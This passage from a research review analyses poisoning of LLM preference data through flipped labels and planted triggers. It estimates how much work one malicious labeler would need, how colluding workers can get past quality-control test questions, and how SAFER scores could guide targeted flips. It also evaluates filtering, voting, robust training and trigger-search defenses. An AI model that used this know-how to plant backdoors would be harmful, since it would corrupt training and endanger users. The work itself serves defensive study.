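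In most of the experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr 7B with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from votes on single answers and does not need pairs. They simulated the votes and mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones. To establish an upper bound, they first gave the attacker privileged access to place false answers to plain questions directly in the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 93% of open-ended answers.

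The attack was less effective when carried out by an ordinary user. On questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the user had added the target question to the prompts. With only two options, guessing would give about 51% too. The attack worked better with false financial headlines, where the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

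The open-ended results are more informative than the multiple-choice ones because few people ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. The attack made the model include a particular security flaw in 60% of its coding solutions. But it mostly failed to make the model produce invented facts or false headlines, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, only 16% of answers contained the falsehood. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already does than to override what it has learned, which fits the pattern under PPO.

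When Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, the false statement appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but the effect is far weaker than 51% or 65%. Their results are better evidence about training on individual votes than about DPO.

The attack still worked when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 clean ones, with the model choosing the false headline 73% of the time. But a company that trains on its users' votes could receive far more than 100 honest votes for each false one, and might filter out or down-weight the false ones, so the experiment doesn't show that one user could change a commercial model.

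### Whether a larger dataset helps

Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all report poisoning rates for preference data from the same collection of about 42,500 pairs. Their results therefore cannot show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data (0.5%) or a fixed number of pairs (212). In a dataset of a million pairs, 0.5% would be 5,000 pairs.

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the success of poisoning seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger,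 but 100 were not. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share.

This may not hold for preference data, where a labeler may only vote on the answers. The clean documents also never contained the trigger, so adding more of them did not contradict the poison. Adding honest labels on an ordinary subject would contradict false labels on it.

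Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, make it possible to state this more exactly. They analyze a simplified form of DPO in which a fixed list of numerical features describes each answer and training adjusts only the weight on each feature. Let *d* be the difference between the features of the better answer and those of the worse one, and *m* the margin by which the policy currently favors the better answer, as the DPO loss measures it. An honest label contributes −βσ(−*m*)*d* to the gradient of the loss, and a flipped label contributes βσ(*m*)*d*. Since σ(*m*) and σ(−*m*) always sum to one, the flip changes the gradient by

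$$\beta\,\sigma(m)\,d + \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,d = \beta d$$

The margin has dropped out, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount at every point in training. The attacker's problem becomes one of finding flips whose shifts add up to the right total. That total must cancel *g*, the gradient of the clean loss at the policy the attacker wants, which measures how strongly the honest data pulls away from it. If no feature vector is longer than 1, no single shift is longer than 2β, and the attacker needs at least

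$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no choice of *K* flips can succeed. Roughly, these hold when the flips are individually weak and push in different directions.

The formula helps explain when more data protects a model. The loss is a sum over all pairs, so doubling the honest data on a subject roughly doubles both *g* and the minimum number of flips. But if the attacker wants to change behavior only on prompts with a trigger that no honest labeler has used, more honest pairs barely affect *g*. The minimum number of flips can then stay constant as the dataset grows, much as in pretraining.

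Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made models easier to poison in practice. The formula does not imply the opposite, because lowering β also shrinks the data's contribution to *g*. The result is exact only for the simplified model, since the effect of a flip changes during training in a full language model. Yang and colleagues tested their attacks on sets of 50 to 401 pairs, and defined each target by first choosing 7 or 10 labels to flip. Their experiments therefore show that the algorithms can find a small attack when one exists, but not that a harmful target would need so few flips.

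Someone who can insert whole pairs has more freedom. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds on how many such pairs are needed to force a model to adopt a chosen policy. The upper bound grows linearly with the original dataset, so a number of pairs proportional to the dataset is enough. Yang and colleagues mistakenly summarize this as a requirement. The lower bound for DPO falls as the dataset grows and eventually becomes meaningless, so the theory does not rule out a small attack on a large dataset.

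Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes less vulnerable than RLHF with a reward model as the attacker's target moves further from the starting policy. This conflicts with the experiments, probably because their analysis assumes that the reinforcement learning stage finds the best possible policy for the corrupted reward, which PPO often does not do in practice. The comparison also depends on the lower bound that becomes weak for large datasets.

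A larger dataset can even help an attacker who sees all of it. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models with a fixed set of features. When there are many more preference pairs than features, many patterns of flipped labels produce the same reward model, and the attacker can compute the pattern with the fewest flips. In simulations, this reduced the number of flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

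Kusaka and colleagues then applied the method to an attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make models trained with DPO give longer answers. The method reduced the number of flips by 20–30% on a dataset of 160,800 pairs and by 8–13% on one of 73,907. It gave no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the features outnumbered the training examples. On the largest dataset, the attack with fewer flips also lengthened the answers less. Even a 30% reduction there leaves about 5,600 flips, and a labeler who sees only the assigned pairs could not work out which labels to flip.

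### One labeler's workload

The table estimates how much work each attack would take on the dataset of about 42,500 pairs, at three minutes per comparison, a figure chosen only for illustration. It compares each total with one person's share if a team of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, divided the work equally.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Pairs | Hours | Share of one labeler's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
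| DPO, selected flips (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 0.5% | 212 | 11 | 20% |
| DPO, random flips plus 22 SFT examples (Sanderson and colleagues) | 1% | 425 | 21 | 40% |
| DPO, random flips (Sanderson and colleagues) | 2% | 851 | 43 | 80% |
| PPO, with poisoned SFT data (Rando and Tramèr) | 5% | 2,127 | 106 | 200% |

One person in a team of 40 could therefore supply enough false labels for any of the DPO attacks, but would lack the information needed to choose the best labels to flip. The PPO attack would take two people working together, or one who labeled twice the average amount. All four attacks require a trigger in the prompt, so the labeler would have to be able to write prompts as well as label responses.

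An evaluator can produce poisoned pairs faster by ranking several answers at once. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, so 24 such tasks would yield the 851 pairs for the random DPO attack. But those pairs would cover only 24 prompts, and the backdoor might not generalize as well as one trained on hundreds of prompts.

With 1,000 labelers, each would contribute about 43 pairs to this dataset on average. Flipping a random 2% of the pairs would then take 20 labelers, though a specialist could still reach several hundred pairs alone.

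It is also unclear whether planting a backdoor through DPO depends on the number of flipped pairs or their share of the dataset. If the number matters, as with the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study, about a week of full-time labeling could be enough for a dataset of any size. If the share matters, poisoning 2% of a 160,800-pair dataset would mean flipping about 3,200 pairs, or four weeks' work for one person.

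## Defenses: vetting labelers, cleaning data and checking trained models

If one labeler can produce enough false labels for a DPO backdoor in about a week, the attack is easiest to stop before those labels enter the dataset. Casper and colleagues had this stage in mind when they called the problem tractable.

### Test questions

Developers usually check paid labelers by mixing in questions with known answers. These are hard to find for preference data, where many pairs have no clearly right answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, used an existing reward model to pick the pairs it predicted with the highest confidence. Among the top 10% of pairs by confidence, the model's predictions matched the human labels more than 90% of the time in most of the six public datasets they examined.

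They then compared these realistic test questions with the obvious kind used in surveys ("Please select the first option") on 90 paid annotators. Annotators who passed every test question labeled the remaining pairs more accurately than those who failed at least one. This gap was wider with the realistic questions; the obvious ones mostly catch people who are not reading at all.

Liu and colleagues also analyzed a scheme that pays a bonus to labelers who pass. If effort were fixed, the role of luck in who passes would shrink exponentially as the developer added test questions. But a labeler who is passing comfortably can put in less effort until passing is uncertain again. The variance of the outcome then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of test questions, so increasing the test from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

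The labelers in this analysis vary in effort, from fully committed to guessing at random, but none deliberately picks the worse answer. A poisoner can answer the test questions honestly, collect the bonus and lie elsewhere. Suppose a labeler flips labels only on one subject, which makes up 2% of the assigned pairs. A set of 50 representative test questions has a 36% chance of including none on that subject. Otherwise, it will usually include only one or two, which an honest person might also get wrong. If the labeler lies only when a prompt contains an invented trigger, no test question will contain that trigger.

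Labelers can also work together to identify the test questions, because developers have a limited stock and reuse them. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) showed that a group of workers can identify the repeated questions by pooling what they have seen. *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* describes the tools, a browser plug-in and a shared server, and reports that the most common countermeasures don't work in practical scenarios.

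### Separate roles and majority votes

A developer can make triggers much harder to plant by having one person write the prompt and another, chosen at random, rank the answers. A malicious writer can still add "SUDO" to a prompt, but an honest rater will usually choose the safe answer, which trains the model to behave well when the trigger is present. A malicious rater would have to wait for a suitable word to appear in someone else's prompt.

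When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned Mistral 7B, flipping randomly chosen preference labels with a trigger did more damage than flipping carefully selected labels without one. They concluded that developers should protect the integrity of prompts when collecting preferences. Separating prompt writers from labelers is awkward in open-ended conversations, though, because the person chatting with the model often also picks the answer that continues the conversation.

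Another option is to ask several people about each pair and take a majority vote. Suppose that 5% of labelers are malicious, that the developer assigns three raters to each pair at random, and that honest raters never err. The attackers then control the result only when at least two of the three are malicious:

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.0073$$

The share of false labels falls from 5% to about 0.7%, at triple the labeling cost. With five raters it falls to about 0.1%.

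Honest raters also make mistakes, however, which weakens this defense. If every honest rater has the same chance of picking the better answer, InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% implies that the chance is about 84%. A malicious rater can then often win a three-person vote because an honest rater makes a mistake. Under these assumptions, if 5% of raters are malicious, they add 4.2 percentage points of wrong labels when one person rates each pair and 3.8 points when three people do. Voting roughly halves the overall share of wrong labels, from 21% to 11%, but nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting honest mistakes. Real raters probably agree more often on clear-cut safety questions, where voting would work better.

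Separating the roles already provides most of the protection against an attack that depends on a trigger. Even with one rater per pair, and allowing for mistakes by honest raters, about 79% of the labels on triggered prompts would favor the better answer. A majority vote among three raters would raise this to 89% but triple the labeling cost.

Both defenses depend on random assignment from a large pool. If two of ten specialists in a narrow field are working together, both will sit on about one in fifteen randomly assigned panels of three, and on more if workers can choose their own tasks or one person holds several accounts.

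### Methods that make lying unprofitable

Economists have long studied voting rules under which no voter gains by misreporting their preferences, a property called strategyproofness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to labelers who want to pull the model toward their own tastes.

One of their examples has two labelers and two features of an answer, such as brevity and warmth. The first labeler values only brevity and the second only warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both features, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so a method that maximizes the total picks A. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their reports on warmth cancel out. B then wins by ¾ to ½, and the first labeler gets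 the answer they prefer.

In the worst case, a single labeler can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. The proof uses a labeler who exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody else, which is close to what a trigger does. However, full protection can also lead to a bad policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labelers, any fully strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best policy. Such a method must either always follow one particular labeler or always choose between the same two options, and both can lead to a result that nearly everyone opposes.

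Their compromise fits a separate reward function to each labeler and takes the median of each weight, with an allowance for uncertainty. A few extreme labelers cannot move the median far, and the gain from lying shrinks as each person labels more pairs. The result is theoretical and assumes that rewards are linear in a known set of features. It also needs a lot of data from each person, which is hard to get when many labelers split one dataset.

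A more basic limitation is that strategyproofness only gives people a reason to report what they really want. A saboteur wants the harmful answer, so any protection against them has to come from the median.

### Cleaning the preference data

After collecting the labels, a developer can look for suspicious pairs and remove them. A harmful prompt isn't evidence of poisoning, because honest labelers write them too. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) explain in *Competition Report* that labelers building a safety dataset try to provoke bad behavior and then mark the least harmful answer. A poisoned pair differs from an honest one only in the label and perhaps a few characters of the prompt.

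Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters from image classification on datasets in which 5% of the pairs were poisoned:

- Spectral filtering looks for examples that stand apart in the model's last layer. The poisoned pairs did not separate from the clean ones, even though the backdoor worked.
- Gradient clustering groups examples by how they would change the model. The clusters that consisted mostly of poison contained only one to five examples, too few to matter.
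- High-loss filtering removes the examples that the model fits worst. Removing the worst 10% missed most of the poison.
- Low-loss filtering removes the examples that the model fits best. It caught about 60% of the flips the attacker had selected for their influence, but did poorly against random ones.

Even the 60% result would leave 2% of the original data poisoned, four times the rate at which selected label flips had worked against Llama 2. Kusaka and colleagues also report that existing defenses were of limited help in earlier experiments. They consider the most realistic attacker to be a labeler who can only change labels.

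COBRA (Haider, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) addresses malicious feedback with a reward based on consensus. Consensus is a sensible test when many people have judged similar pairs, but there are few judgments to compare when every example of a trigger comes from the same person, so the method would benefit from separating the roles first.

More recently, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, scored preference pairs using a reward model's internal activity. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for the features that differed most between chosen and rejected answers in about 102,000 safety-related pairs, and had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety. This left 32 features, including one that responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Each pair's score is the difference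 between its chosen and rejected answers on these features, adjusted for length. A low score suggests that the labeler chose the less safe answer.

Dropping the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and retraining raised the reward model's safety score from 92.30 to 94.20 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 94.86 to 96.46 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Dropping a random 4% instead gave 92.97 and 94.32. Removing more than 4% by score helped less, probably because it discarded useful borderline cases.

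The same scores can guide an attack. Flipping the 5% of pairs with the highest scores reduced the larger model's safety score from 94.86 to 75.14, while random flips at the same rate lowered it by less than one point. The targeted flips slightly raised the model's chat score, to 90.50, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the damage.

Shi and colleagues did not test whether their cleaning method removes deliberate poison, but the scoring formula suggests that it might. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of a pair's score. The pairs that are most damaging to flip therefore get the lowest scores, and the filter targets low-scoring pairs. A trigger in the prompt would not necessarily hide them, since the score compares the two answers. This reasoning assumes that the features remain reliable, but a real developer would have to find them using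 a reward model trained on the poisoned data. A filter for safety would also miss an attack that promotes a brand or makes answers longer.

### Training that tolerates false labels

Instead of finding the false labels, a developer can try to train in a way that limits their effect. Earlier methods mostly treated false labels as random errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's version of DPO from 2024 assumes that each label has the same probability ε of being wrong. If ℓ(*z*) is the ordinary loss for a pair and ℓ(−*z*) the loss with its label reversed, the corrected loss is

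$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on the true labels. The errors cancel only if the flips are random, and an attacker can flip labels non-randomly.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) designed Trim-K, a defense against deliberate label flips, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It builds on their earlier finding that, in a simplified form of DPO, flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The size of the shift is the same whichever answer is labeled "chosen", so an attacker cannot disguise it. Trim-K ranks all pairs by this size and drops the top *K* without trying to identify which labels are false. The developer sets *K* to the largest number of flips they expect.

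The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Reddit and flipped 30% of the labels as a severe stress test. The table shows how far each trained policy diverged from one trained by DPO on clean data, with zero meaning no difference. "Regularization" is a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The targeted attack, from Yang and colleagues' earlier paper, is meant to push the policy in the opposite direction from honest training.

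| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularization alone | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with regularization | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction for random errors works well against random errors, but it does worse than no defense when the attack is deliberate, whether or not it is targeted. Under the targeted attack, it leaves the policy almost four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO does.

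Trim-K's best result, a reduction in divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, comes from an attack that flips the 48,000 pairs with the highest impact, which are the same pairs the defense removes. The remaining divergence comes from losing that data, since trimming a clean dataset by the same amount also gives 0.018. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K dropped only 42% of the flipped pairs, and on its own it did slightly worse than no defense. It did much better when combined with regularization, but most of the benefit came from the regularization, and trimming reduced the divergence by only a further 9.3%.

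A method designed to handle shifts in the population whose preferences the data represents, rather than attacks, did even better against the targeted attack, at 0.103. It also moved the policy by 0.096 when there was no attack.

These drawbacks matter because a real attacker would probably control far less than 30% of the labels. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack at lower rates on three smaller datasets. When the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, Trim-K with regularization left the policy at least twice as far from the clean one as ordinary DPO did. The defense helped consistently only when the attacker flipped 20% or more. Most of the backdoors described in earlier sections needed 5% or less.

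Those backdoors also used triggers, which these experiments did not include. The mathematical guarantees apply only to the same simplified (log-linear) form of DPO, and only if *K* is at least the true number of flips. The main experiment used this form, with 384 features. In a full language model, a ranking computed at the start may become wrong during training.

### Searching a trained model for triggers

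If poisoned data gets past these defenses, the developer can still look for a backdoor in the finished model. Rando, Croce and colleagues ran a competition in 2024 to test how well this works. They used Rando and Tramèr's attack to plant a different trigger in each of five copies of LLaMA-2 7B. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that made its answers as harmful as possible, as judged by a clean reward model.

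The organizers received 12 valid entries. The average rewards for the five models added up to −37.7 with the real triggers, 12.0 without a trigger and −33.4 with the winning team's triggers. The runner-up found one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and another, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", except for its exclamation mark.

A model stores each token as a list of numbers, and training on a trigger changes the numbers for its tokens more than usual. The top two teams therefore compared the five models and looked for the tokens whose numbers differed most. For four of the models, this let the winners narrow a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates, few enough to search by trial and error.

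A developer is unlikely to have several copies of a model that differ mainly in how they were poisoned. The third-placed team, which did not rely on comparing models, scored only −20.4. The organizers also made the search easier by poisoning 25% of the data, five times the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor first appeared, and by revealing that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Most importantly, contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas a developer has to decide whether one exists, and a failed search is weak evidence that it does not.

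A successful search can also be ambiguous. For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the real trigger but produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. Unpoisoned models also have strings that defeat their safety training, so finding one does not prove that anyone planted it, and training the model to ignore it might leave the real backdoor in place.

The contestants received the preference data without the poison, but a developer has the actual training data and can search it for unusual strings that often appear in prompts where the labeler chose the more harmful answer. An invented word in 212 prompts from one person should stand out. An ordinary phrase such as "I need an honest answer, no games", the trigger in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, would be harder to spot, especially if several labelers used it.

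The developer also needs to retest the model after every further round of training, because a later stage can revive a backdoor that an earlier one suppressed.

### Replacing the human labeler

The most direct defense against malicious labelers is to avoid using human labelers. Scoring answers by a fixed rule, as in the usual form of GRPO, makes this possible for mathematics and code, but not for judgments such as whether an answer is harmful. Most of the attacks in this literature target such judgments.

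Automatic scoring also leaves other ways to poison training. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), cited by Sanderson and colleagues, poisoned GRPO in a decentralized system where untrusted computers generated some of the answers. Whoever writes the scoring rule or the tests can influence training too, and a mistake in either affects every answer it scores.

For harmlessness labels, the practical substitute for human labelers is an AI model that compares answers using written instructions. It cannot be bribed or recruited, but it may itself have been trained on human preferences. If those preferences contained a backdoor, the AI labeler could choose harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared, and would do so consistently across the dataset. Majority voting would not help if the voters were copies of the same model. The test questions that Liu and colleagues propose have a similar weakness because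 a reward model selects them and supplies the expected answers, although human experts can review the selection.

People would also still write many of the prompts, so a malicious user or contractor could look for wording that misleads the AI labeler and use it repeatedly. A single trick is less likely to work on all human raters because they differ from one another.
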